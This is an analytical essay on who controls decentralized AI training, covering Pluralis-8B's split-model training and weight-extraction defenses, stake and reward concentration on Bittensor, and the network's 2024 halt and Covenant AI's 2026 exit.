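As an alternative supply, Covenant-72B is about as secure as a model can be, though it adds little in practice because companies had already published better open models of the same size. But its open release rules out joint consent, because a rule that three of five parties must agree has no effect once anyone can run the model alone.

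Keeping the finished model private would not have solved this, because every participant already had a complete copy and could have kept, used or published it. If each of 20 participants had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 70 participants, it would be about 51%. Opening the run to more people made it harder for any one of them to stop the training, but it also let more people release the model on their own. Joint consent could remain necessary after training only if no participant ever held the whole model.

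## Pluralis-8B: a model meant to be held by no one

Pluralis, a start-up that Alexander Long founded in December 2023, splits a model into pieces and gives each contributor's machine only one. Its system, Agora, trained Pluralis-8B this way in May and June 2026. The design comes closer to requiring joint consent than the earlier training runs did, because nobody can run a model without the cooperation of whoever holds the missing pieces. In the Pluralis-8B run, however, Pluralis itself held every piece.

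Long's reasons for splitting the model are mostly economic. In Pluralis Research's *A Third Path*, he proposes paying contributors with part-ownership of the model, which would earn money by charging people to use it. But a contributor with a complete copy could run it privately or sell access more cheaply, leaving the owners with little to share. Long would therefore split the model so that its full weights never exist in one place. He considers this the only compromise his plan makes with open source, but it is a large one, because users could only send the model questions, whereas anyone who downloads Covenant-72B can study it, change it or run it offline.

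Long does not expect cheaper AI to loosen the large companies' control. He compares them to Standard Oil, which became a monopoly while the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5.

### Seven stages

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant trained a complete copy of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the model into seven stages before training. A language model is a stack of layers, or blocks, that process text in order. Pluralis-8B has 32 blocks, with six in the first stage, four in each of the middle five and six in the last. The first stage also turns words into lists of numbers, and the last turns the final numbers into predictions.

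A worker is a machine with a GPU that holds one stage. Each stage had between about 8 and 16 workers, so the run could continue when one of them left. The workers in different stages did not contact each other directly. Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU and hold no weights, carried the data between them:

1. A trainer sends a passage of up to 4,096 tokens to a worker in the first stage.
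2. The worker runs the passage through its blocks and returns the results, known as activations.
3. The trainer takes these to a worker in the next stage, and so on until the last stage predicts each next token and measures the error.
4. The trainer then retraces its route backward, and each worker calculates how its own weights should change.
5. Once a stage's workers have processed 2,048 passages between them, each worker updates its weights.

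Each trainer handles one passage at a time, so Pluralis needed about 745 trainers to keep the GPUs busy. The trainers sent more work to faster machines and skipped any that had failed. The backward pass has to use the same workers as the forward pass, because the copies of a stage differ slightly from one another. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, sending the backward pass to any available worker instead left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

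### What crosses the internet

Splitting a model creates a lot of traffic. Between two stages, each token is a list of 5,120 numbers, so a full passage takes

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits.

At 200 megabits a second, the slowest connection Pluralis accepted, sending this would take more than three seconds. A typical worker in a middle stage finished its calculation in about 0.28 seconds, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

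Agora makes these transfers 100 times smaller, and it does so without rounding anything. Imagine an ant walking on a sheet of cardboard that someone has propped up at an angle in a room. It takes three numbers to give the ant's position in the room, but two are enough for anyone who knows where the cardboard is. Agora keeps the activations on a similar surface. Each block in a language model adds its output to a running total for every token, and Agora allows these additions to point in only about 51 directions out of a possible 5,120. It does this by building the relevant weights, *W*, from two smaller matrices:

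*W* = *Z* × *U*ᵀ

*U* describes the 51 directions and is the same for every stage, while *Z* is the part that training changes. The sender subtracts values that both sides already know and multiplies the rest by *U*, which leaves 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies by *U*ᵀ to recover all 5,120 without loss, because the values that remained after the subtraction lie entirely within those 51 directions.

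The restriction makes the model more limited. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas the same layout without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared its training with a centralized run, but that run had the same restriction, so the comparison cannot show how much the restriction weakens the model.

The workers within a stage also have to be kept synchronized, because each trains on different passages and their copies of the weights drift apart. A single block has about 310 million weights, or 10 billion bits at full precision, and sending all of them would take nearly a minute at 200 megabits a second. Agora instead averages 5% of a stage's weights every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time. It covers every weight within 400 steps, which took about five and a half hours.

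Training continues during the averaging, so a worker's weights may have changed by the time the result arrives. Suppose a weight was 1.00 when the round began and the average across the workers was 0.96. If the worker has since moved it to 1.02, replacing it with 0.96 would erase that progress. Agora applies the difference instead:

1.02 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.98

### The run of May and June 2026

Pluralis-8B trained from May 14 to June 23, 2026, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. The run took 3.08 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP). Covenant-72B took about nineteen times as much compute, estimated roughly as parameters times tokens.

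Outsiders contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, though Pluralis set a limit of 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000 of 60,000, many contributors left at once, perhaps because a hosting company had an outage. This disturbed the model's loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Pluralis stopped the centralized run after 27,000 steps, and until then Pluralis-8B's loss stayed slightly above that run's. Avraham and colleagues judge Pluralis-8B by this loss because they were testing the system, not trying to build a leading model.

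Per unit of computing capacity, the network processed text at 63% of the rate of a centralized group of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. This figure is an average over very different machines. GPUs were busy 87% of the time in the first stage, which Pluralis ran on cloud servers, but only 42% to 50% of the time in the middle stages, where contributors' machines ran. Some of this idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare machines in the middle stages in case contributors left.

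Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation GPUs and one data center model, the L40S, to show that training could work on modest hardware. But half of the machines containing these GPUs had at least 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer usually has, and by late June the L40S was the most common card. Pluralis Research's *Requirements* says people without a suitable machine can rent one from Amazon, Google or several smaller companies, and many contributors probably did. It also requires machines to be in North America, so one or two governments could have authority over most of a network that followed this rule.

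Counted by IP address, 612 clients tried to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them at least once. Most of the others were turned away because the network was full, which was the reason for 89% of rejections. Their software retried automatically, producing 3.3 million requests. Admitted clients waited a median of 5.8 hours to get in. A new worker then spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its weights were included in the averages.

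The run was permissionless, though contributors did have to identify themselves with a Hugging Face account, according to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*.

### Who held the pieces

Pluralis had the whole model throughout the run because it ran workers in every stage: all 8 in the first, all 16 in the last, and 4 in each of the middle five. It also saved copies of every stage to cloud storage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues introduce Agora as a system in which "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but that was true only of each outside contributor.

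Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. Early in the public phase, it still supplied 92% of the computing capacity, according to the run's dashboard, Pluralis Research's *Agora*. The contributors' share grew later. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the first and last stages accounted for 30% of total capacity. If Pluralis's 20 machines in the middle stages were as powerful as its others, its overall share was about 56%.

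Pluralis's workers also did all the averaging. Contributors sent in their weights and received the results. This was for reliability, because if a machine leaves while averaging its part of the weights, nobody gets an average for that part. But contributors had to trust Pluralis to average honestly, and the machines in a stage could not keep their weights in sync without Pluralis.

A service called the Authorizer controlled who could join. It set the hardware requirements and the limit on the number of participants, which Pluralis could change during the run, and assigned each newcomer to a stage. It could also check that a machine was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. Each admitted machine received a signed credential, which other machines could check without contacting the Authorizer. The credentials soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a participant simply by not renewing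 theirs.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed particular Pluralis machines. Their goal is a protocol with no central coordinator. One reason, according to Pluralis Research's *Overview*, is that training should be able to continue, more slowly, if a government revokes cloud contracts at short notice. Pluralis-8B's training could not have continued, because the model's first and last stages were in the cloud.

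Splitting the model left contributors with less power than INTELLECT-1's contributors had, since any of those could have continued the training alone. Pluralis could have finished Pluralis-8B without the contributors. If Pluralis had quit, the contributors would have lacked 12 of the 32 blocks, along with the parts that take in text and produce predictions. Pluralis could also have run or published the finished model without asking them.

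### Stopping people from collecting the pieces

If Pluralis handed the first and last stages to outsiders, a contributor could join, copy one stage, leave, and come back under another name to copy the next. Returning was common even without this motive, with 106 of the 208 admitted clients joining the run more than once.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense in which neighboring stages change their weights from time to time in ways that cancel out. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, 6 and 0.5, held by different people, to get 3. The first person multiplies their number by 4 and the second divides theirs by 4, giving 24 and 0.125. Later they do the same with 5, giving 120 and 0.025. The answer is still 3 each time, but a thief who copied the first number after the first change and the second number after the second change has 24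 and 0.025, which give 0.6.

In a real model, the number 4 becomes a large random matrix, *T*. The software multiplies the weights at the end of one stage, *V*, by *T*, and the weights at the start of the next, *U*, by its inverse:

(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

Both workers then delete *T*. A thief who knows the latest *T* can still match pieces that are one change apart, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before joining.

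To get a usable model, an attacker must now see every stage within three consecutive changes. Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance of this, which depends heavily on the share of machines the attacker controls. In a network with 20 stages of 30 workers each, an attacker with 0.2% of the machines has less than a one in a billion chance of succeeding over a million changes. An attacker with 2% has about a 3% chance in any three consecutive changes, and so is almost certain to succeed eventually. The formula assumes the network reassigns all machines at random after every change. Long and colleagues recommend keeping machines in the same stage, which would make the attack much harder.

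Their experiments used small models. After 10,000 changes, two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters predicted text as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, running the one-billion-parameter model took about 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory. Three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also trained with almost no difference in loss.

Long and colleagues then simulated a theft by assembling mismatched pieces of the one-billion-parameter model. The result was about as bad as a model with random weights. Repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch, and about 80% when they aimed for a better model. So "unextractable" here means that extraction takes a lot of computing, at least by this method. A thief who would otherwise spend $100 million on training might still save up to $40 million.

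An attack that takes far fewer resources is possible if the same data passes between two stages at two different times. A thief who sees it both times can work out how the weights changed in between and match the pieces. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the data is different each time, and a thief who sent fake data to repeat it would stand out from the other workers. But the thief would be noticed only if the network checks for fake data, and the *Overview* lists defenses against hostile participants as future work for Agora.

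All the experiments were simulations on single machines, so nobody has tested the method on a real network of strangers. The method also does not work with AdamW, the training algorithm used for Pluralis-8B. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs that the software would need to adjust that average after each change. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. Because AdamW is only used during training, the method could still protect a finished model.

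The changes would not protect a model from Pluralis. They only stop someone from combining pieces copied at different times, and a party with a worker in every stage can copy all the pieces at once.

### What joint consent would take

The most obvious requirement is that no party, including Pluralis, has machines in every stage. If seven universities each owned one stage, all seven would have to take part whenever anyone used the model. Any of them could block its use, and a power cut at one university would stop it too.

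Agora avoids such stoppages by having several workers hold the same stage, but this makes consent much weaker. If each of the seven stages had twelve independent owners, seven of the 84 owners, one from each stage, could run the model slowly while the other 77 objected. To block it, all twelve owners of at least one stage would have to refuse.

A model can be split among five parties so that any three can run it but no two can. The model has ten stages, one for each possible pair of parties, and only the three parties outside a pair hold that pair's stage. Any two parties are therefore missing one stage, while any three have all ten between them.

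| Arrangement | Fewest parties needed to run the model | Fewest needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B in 2026 | 1 (Pluralis) | 1 (Pluralis) |
| Seven owners with one stage each | 7 | 1 |
| 84 owners, twelve to a stage | 7 | 12 |
| Five owners, ten stages, three owners to a stage | 3 | 3 |

Even in the last arrangement, two parties would have nine of the ten stages between them and could try to train the missing one themselves. Long and colleagues recognize that a thief with part of a model could do this, but they did not measure how much compute it would take. I suspect it would take much less than repairing a model in which every piece is mismatched.

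Several other parts of Agora would have to change. Several independent parties would need to sign the credentials and the software. If one company signs the credentials, it can remove every owner who objects, and an owner who edited the program to refuse certain jobs could fail the Authorizer's check for unmodified copies. Each stage's owners would also have to do their own averaging and keep their own backups.

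Pluralis made one such change in September 2026, when it tested a larger model, Pluralis-13B, on 62.4 billion tokens. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the workers in that run passed data directly to one another and no longer relied on centralized trainers.

The owners would also need to know what they were agreeing to. At present a worker processes whatever an admitted trainer sends. A worker in a middle stage receives 51 numbers for each token and would have trouble telling whether they came from a poem or a request for malware. The owners could agree on a list of permitted uses and have someone check each request before it entered the first stage, but that checker could let a forbidden request through. A stronger safeguard would require several parties to check and sign each request, and every worker would refuse requests without those signatures. This would be slow for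 a chatbot answering millions of questions, but it might suit a few large jobs.

It is unclear who would draw up the list. Pluralis Research wants models to be "owned by the collective", and Long wants contributors to own shares, but sharing income doesn't determine who decides how the models are used. If votes were allocated by computing power, Pluralis might have had a majority in its own run, while a system of one vote per account would let people gain votes by opening more accounts. Owners who earned money from every question would also have a reason to approve uses that outsiders considered dangerous.

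Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. They also warn that their method would prevent anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. To stop such a service, a government would have to find and persuade all the owners of at least one stage, whereas it could have stopped Pluralis-8B by contacting only Pluralis.

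## How concentrated stake and rewards are on Bittensor

Pluralis controlled its training run by holding every piece of the model. On Bittensor, where Covenant-72B was trained, the machines have many owners, but the people with the most stake have the most say over which owners get paid.

### From stake to pay

Each subnet has up to 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026). Miners do the AI work, validators score it, and the subnet's owner writes the rules. Other token holders, called delegators, can put their stake behind a validator for a share of its earnings. About every 72 minutes, the software divides the subnet's new tokens. By default, the owner gets 18%, the miners get 41%, and the validators and their delegators get 41%. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, owners can now change this split, as long as miners get at least 33%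 and validators at most 50%.

A formula called Yuma Consensus turns the validators' scores into pay. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. If validator *i* has a share Sᵢ of the stake and gives miner *j* a score of Wᵢⱼ, the software does the following:

1. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that score or a higher one. This is the stake-weighted median, cⱼ.
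2. It cuts any score above the median down to the median: W̄ᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, cⱼ). This is called clipping.
3. It adds up each miner's clipped scores, weighted by stake: Rⱼ = S₁W̄₁ⱼ + S₂W̄₂ⱼ + …
4. It pays each miner in proportion to Rⱼ.

Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake, and there are two miners. The largest validator gives miner A 0.8 and miner B 0.2. The other two prefer B and give A 0.2 and B 0.8. The median for A is 0.8, because the largest validator has more than half the stake by itself. The median for B is only 0.2, because the two validators who like B have 40% between them. The software therefore cuts their scores for B from 0.8 to 0.2:

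A: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.56

B: 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.20

Miner A gets 0.56 ÷ 0.76, or 74% of the miners' pay. Without clipping, A would have got 56%.

Validators' pay depends on their stake and on how much of their scoring survives the clipping, averaged over time. If the scores stay the same, every 100 new tokens end up like this:

| Recipient | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Subnet owner | 18.0 |
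| Miner A | 30.2 |
| Miner B | 10.8 |
| Validator with 60% of the stake | 32.4 |
| Validator with 25% | 5.4 |
| Validator with 15% | 3.2 |

The largest validator has 60% of the stake but gets 79% of the validators' pay, and if it stakes its earnings, its lead grows. If it also secretly runs miner A, it collects 62.6 of every 100 tokens, however bad A's work is. These figures leave out a part of the validators' share that goes to people who stake TAO without choosing a subnet.

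Clipping works much better when nobody has a majority. In an example from Bittensor, three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. The largest scores one miner 0.6, but the others score it 0.2 and 0.1, and it ends up the lowest paid of the three miners. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the protection depends on an honest majority of stake, but even that may not be enough. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep that share if honest miners did 60% of the useful work and the validators agreed closely on the scores. When the scores varied more, honest miners had to do 73% of the work, because disagreement makes cheating easier to hide.

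Paying validators to agree also gave them a reason to copy. Bittensor's *Validating* says that validators who copied everyone else's scores used to earn more per token than those who did the evaluating. Subnets can now keep scores encrypted until they are out of date, but this helps only if the miners' rankings change in the meantime. Where copying continues, ten validators who agree may all be relying on the same evaluation.

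By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake may act as validators and score others. The minimum stake is about 1,000 TAO, but the guide says competing usually takes 20,000 or more. In March 2026, 20,000 TAO was worth about $7 million, though delegators can supply much of the stake. A subnet's owner can score miners without ranking in the top 128 or holding the minimum stake.

### What Lui and Sun measured

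*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the most detailed study of stake on Bittensor. It is based on 6,664,830 daily records from March 20, 2023, to February 12, 2025, covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets then active.

One of their measures is the Gini coefficient. It takes the difference between every pair of holdings, averages these differences, and divides by twice the average holding:

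*G* = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) ÷ (2*n*² × average holding)

Here *n* is the number of holders, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The result is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one of many holders has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the holders' shares of the total, so ten equal holders give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and a single holder gives 1.

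Neither the Gini coefficient nor the HHI measures control directly. In Dana's club, where one backer has 510 of the 1,000 tokens and can win every vote, the Gini coefficient is only 0.50 and the HHI is 0.26. A network of 10,000 wallets in which 100 wallets hold 1% each and the rest hold nothing has a Gini coefficient of 0.99, but 51 wallets would have to cooperate to get a majority.

Lui and Sun's main results, across subnets, were:

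| Measure | Stake, all wallets | Stake, validators only | Rewards, all wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Mean HHI | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Median share of the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 66% | 24% |

On all but three subnets, the top 1% of wallets held at least half the stake. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority of the stake. How alarming this is depends on the number of wallets, since 1% is three wallets on a subnet of 300 but 150 on a subnet of 15,000. Some subnets in the study have 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than can take part at once, so the totals probably include many that had left. In the study's snapshots over time, the median subnet needed 1–2% of wallets for a majority, which would be about three to five wallets on a full subnet of 256.

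Bittensor looks less concentrated by the HHI than by the Gini coefficient because the many miners with almost no stake raise the Gini coefficient but barely affect the HHI. The average HHI of 0.14 is what seven equal holders would produce, and it is just below 0.15, the threshold for a moderately concentrated market on the US antitrust scale that Lui and Sun cite. Only validators' stake counts in scoring, and their average HHI of 0.09 is equivalent to eleven equal validators. But some subnets were far more concentrated. The highest validator HHI was 0.47, so one validator must have held at least 47% of the validators' stake on that subnet. On most subnets, a few validators acting together could probably have decided who got paid, but the averages don't show that one could have done it alone.

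Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. A subnet's HHI had a correlation of −0.67 with its number of wallets and −0.59 with its age, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Concentration leveled off at an HHI of about 0.08 after six months. Older subnets have also had more time to gain wallets, so it is hard to tell whether size or age matters more.

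### Does stake matter more than good work?

For validators, Lui and Sun found that rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake, but only about 0.50 with performance. For miners, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. They conclude that Bittensor rewards economic power much more than quality.

The result for validators follows from the formula, which multiplies their scores by their stake. The result for miners is less convincing because Lui and Sun measured performance by "trust", the fraction of a miner's total score that remains after clipping. In the example above, miner A has a trust of 1 and miner B has 0.45, even if B does better work. A useless miner that every validator scores at 0.01 also has a trust of 1. Trust therefore measures how much validators agree about a miner, and Bittensor has since stopped calculating it.

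A miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for miners' pay. Miners who earn a lot may have more tokens to stake, which would produce a correlation between stake and pay without stake increasing their pay.

### A cap on stake

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. In their tests on past records, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, or from a few wallets to about 50 on a full subnet. Gentler methods, such as counting the logarithm of each wallet's stake, only doubled or tripled that share.

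As with quadratic voting, a large holder could get around the cap by spreading tokens over many wallets. Past records can't show how many people would do this, because nobody had a reason to while there was no cap. Splitting would be at least somewhat harder on Bittensor, since each wallet would need its own place on the subnet and its own permission to score.

Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a decentralized AI company that could benefit from doubts about Bittensor. But their data come from a public ledger, so other researchers can check the calculations.

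### Wallets are not people

One person can own many wallets, and one wallet can hold many people's stake. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues) shows that splitting wallets can make a network look either more or less equal than it is. Suppose two people have 10 tokens each, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If one of them moves a token to a second wallet, the wallets hold 10, 9 and 1, and the coefficient rises to 0.30 even though nobody has become richer. The HHI falls from 0.50 to about 0.46.

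Yaish and colleagues also prove that a better formula can't solve the problem. Someone who owns every token could keep half in each of two wallets, or 90% in one and 10% in the other. A normal measure of inequality must rate the second arrangement as more unequal, but a measure unaffected by wallet splitting must rate them the same, because one person owns everything in both cases. They show that any measure unaffected by splitting depends only on total wealth, so it gives the same score to an equal network and an unequal one with the same total.

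Delegation can separate ownership of TAO from control over scoring. In April 2026, the crypto exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator by TAO staked on root, where people stake without choosing a subnet (Gaspar (2026), *State of Bittensor*, using public data). Much of that stake may belong to Kraken's customers. If so, counting Kraken as one holder exaggerates how unequally people own TAO. That count is still about right for measuring control over scoring, because Kraken submits the scores and its customers can limit that power only by moving their stake.

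Staking transactions sometimes show that wallets are acting together. Flowsniper Research's *The Coordination Map* examined 8.1 million of these transactions over ten months, on a network with 74,067 distinct wallets. It found 420 clusters but attributed 285 of them to crowds leaving a failing subnet at the same time. The clearest case included two wallets that moved stake 14,311 times between them, with 96% of the moves within a minute of each other. The same program almost certainly ran both, though the ledger can't prove they had the same owner.

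### Dynamic TAO

Lui and Sun's data end on February 12, 2025, because Bittensor changed its rules the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets, with votes weighted by stake. In *Dynamic TAO*, Rao, Dr. Nick and 0xcacti call this an "apathetic oligarchic voting system". Validators had too many subnets to assess and lost nothing if they didn't try. They could also favor the subnets where they worked, and subnet owners could offer them a share of the revenue for their votes.

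The new system, also called dynamic TAO, replaced the vote with a market. Each subnet got its own token and a pool where people could trade it for TAO. The price was the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the number of subnet tokens in it, and each subnet's share of new TAO was

its token price ÷ the sum of all subnets' token prices.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so the price is 0.100 TAO per token. Every trade must keep the product of the two amounts the same, so someone who puts in 100 TAO gets 909 subnet tokens. The pool then has 1,100 TAO and 9,091 subnet tokens, and the price is 0.121. This purchase would increase the subnet's share of new TAO by about a fifth. The software averages the price over time to make brief manipulation less effective.

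Stake still decides who gets paid within a subnet, but dynamic TAO changed which stake counts. A validator's weight is now

subnet tokens + 0.18 × TAO staked on root.

This makes it much cheaper to gain influence over a single subnet. In August 2026, 1,000 TAO would have bought about 17,500 tokens of a subnet called Targon. The same TAO staked on root would have counted as 180 tokens on Targon, almost a hundred times less, but it would also have counted on every other subnet where the validator worked.

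Buying a majority on an established subnet would be much harder. Targon had 5.91 million tokens, of which 2.41 million were in the pool, and the TAO staked on root counted as up to 0.97 million more. Buying the entire pool would have given someone only about 35% of the total. New subnets have far fewer tokens. Rao and colleagues warned that manipulating them would be "trivial" if only subnet tokens counted, which is partly why they kept TAO stake in the formula. A new subnet pays its participants up to 7,200 tokens a day, so if they kept everything they earned, they would outweigh the root stakers after about four and a half months.

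### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later studies do not repeat Lui and Sun's calculations, so it is unclear whether stake within subnets has become more or less concentrated. Extreme concentration is still possible, since one validator on Subnet 3 had about 92% of the stake weight after the Covenant run. A validator with that much stake sets the median for every miner.

Dynamic TAO did let more people influence how TAO is divided among subnets, but fewer than its designers hoped. On May 1, 2026, according to Gaspar, only 21% of TAO was in subnets, while 50% was on root. Only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders in a week. On over a third of them, the 20 largest holders did most of the trading, and on many, the 20 to 50 largest held most of the tokens in circulation. Rao and colleagues had argued that the market would be hard to manipulate because a cheat would have to bribe a vast number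 of people. On some subnets, 20 might be enough. (Gaspar owns a company that supplied some of this data, and says he would benefit from more interest in Bittensor.)

Money was also unevenly spread among the subnets. The top ten, or 8% of them, accounted for 32% of the combined token price in May 2026. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, describes a feedback loop in which subnets that attract more money receive more new TAO, which could make the largest ones more and more dominant. His data on 128 subnets over 406 days don't show this happening. Tokens in the smallest third gained 317% a year against TAO, while those in the largest third lost 50%. Part of the reason is that the same purchase moves the price more in a small pool. Few investors could have collected these gains, though, because trading costs would have exceeded the returns for someone investing $100,000.

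Flowsniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* compared 25 large validators and found that four of them gave their delegators the best returns on 91% of subnets, and one of them did so on 52%. These figures don't measure voting power, because a validator can pay the best return while holding very little stake, but the firm's later article on a proposal to change root staking, *Root Reborn*, treats them as shares of voting power. The first article also says the firm has no commercial relationship with tao.bot, one of the four validators, whereas the second says the firm operates it.

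The Root Reborn proposal would give large validators back some of the power they lost in 2025. Each root validator would choose which subnets' tokens to buy with the earnings of the people who stake through it, and these purchases would raise those tokens' prices. Bittensor now directs validators to instructions for Root Reborn, so the network has probably adopted some version of it.

A different rule affected miners the most. In November 2025, Bittensor began dividing new TAO among subnets according to how much money was flowing into and out of each one. Miners often sell the tokens they earn, which counts as money flowing out, so owners could increase their subnet's share by not paying miners. Gaspar reports that by April 16, 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99% of miners' rewards. Miners on those subnets received almost none of the 41% allotted to them.

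Bittensor later went back to using prices, but now reduces a subnet's share in proportion to the miners' pay it withholds. It also favors the leading subnets. By default, the software compares each subnet's share with that of the 32nd-ranked subnet. A subnet with twice that share keeps 89% of its own, and one with half keeps 11%. The software then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This was the third new formula in less than two years, and whoever controls Bittensor's software upgrades can replace it again.

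## Who can change Bittensor: the July 2024 halt and Covenant AI's exit

The Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor, holds all three keys that control the network's software upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance*, a page from mid-2026, calls the keyholders the triumvirate. Together they have full administrator rights, or "sudo". Any two of them can replace the software that runs the ledger, including the formulas that determine who gets paid.

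### The triumvirate, the senate and the foundation

Two of the three keyholders must sign any change to Bittensor. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the keyholders were employees of the foundation, so they may count as only one independent party.

Token holders once had a say through a senate of up to twelve large validators. The triumvirate proposed a change, more than half the senate had to approve it, and a member of the triumvirate then closed the vote. The senate could reject proposals but not make them. To join, a validator needed more than 2% of all the stake on the network, including stake delegated to it, according to Learn Bittensor. If every seat was full, a newcomer could replace the member with the least stake only by having more. By mid-2026 Bittensor had removed the senate's vote from the software, which left token holders with no formal vote on upgrades.

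The machines that add new blocks to Bittensor's ledger are separate from the validators that score AI work on the subnets. On many blockchains, who runs these machines depends on stake, but on Bittensor the foundation controlled them. Gaspar reports that in February 2026 co-founder Jacob Steeves presented a plan to switch to nominated proof of stake. Under that system, token holders use their stake to back the block producers they prefer.

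### Thirty-five minutes in July 2024

The foundation used its control over the block producers after a theft. On May 22, 2024, someone used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), the attacker changed only the file that handles wallets, adding code to steal them.

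The attacker waited until July 2 and began emptying wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it stopped all transactions by putting the block producers behind a firewall, so that no other machine could connect to the chain. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* gives this timeline. Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, worked with the team behind wTAO, a version of TAO for use on Ethereum, to trap some of the stolen money before it could leave through the bridge between the two blockchains.

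The halt protected people whose wallets the attacker could open but had not yet emptied. If the attacker took the $8 million at a steady rate over those 35 minutes, another hour would have cost victims about $14 million, though the attacker might have emptied the wallets before then. The halt could not recover the stolen tokens, and it froze the tokens of everyone who had never installed the fake software. Miners' machines kept working, but validators could not submit new scores for them.

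A firewall is a setting on the machines themselves, so the foundation could stop the whole ledger alone, without a senate vote or the upgrade keys. It did so within fifteen minutes of noticing the theft.

### Dare's charges and Steeves's answers

Covenant AI ran Templar, Grail and Basilica, three of Bittensor's fifteen most valuable subnets, and trained Covenant-72B on Templar. Its founder, Sam Dare, had worked at the foundation. On April 9, 2026, Dare announced that Covenant was leaving because Steeves still controlled the network. Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, according to The TAO Daily.

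Steeves replied the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports.

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer | What the ledger can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do that. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which affected emissions as any sale would | What each subnet received, what known wallets sold, and whether anyone used administrator rights to change emissions |
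| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | Dare closed the channels himself. Steeves stopped him from deleting criticism for a while, then restored the ability | Nothing, because the channels were on Discord, a private chat service |
| He deprecated Covenant's subnet infrastructure on his own | He isn't sure what this means | Nothing, unless Dare names a particular change to the software |
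| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and his sales are always visible | The size and timing of sales from known wallets, but not the motive |
| He controls the triumvirate and changes the network whenever he likes | No answer | Who signed each upgrade and when, but not who made the decision |

Gaspar thinks Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. But in his replies, Steeves confirmed two of the facts behind them, that he sold the tokens and that he stopped Dare from deleting posts. He and Dare disagree about the scale and the reasons.

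Both sides could be partly right about emissions. Under the money-flow formula used at the time, any large holder could reduce a subnet's emissions by selling that subnet's tokens. Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets weren't running and were burning almost all of their miners' pay. More than half of Bittensor's subnets were burning that much too, so the burning alone doesn't explain why he sold Covenant's tokens. The ledger could show whether he also sold the tokens of those other subnets.

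Steeves's claim that he cannot suspend emissions depends on the other keyholders being independent. Two signatures are enough to change the rules for emissions, and any change would appear on the ledger. Neither The Block nor Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) reports a change aimed at Covenant.

The most serious evidence about the triumvirate came from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement. Yellow reports that the site claimed 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. In each case, according to the site, he signed first and the other two keyholders followed within minutes, with no documented public discussion.

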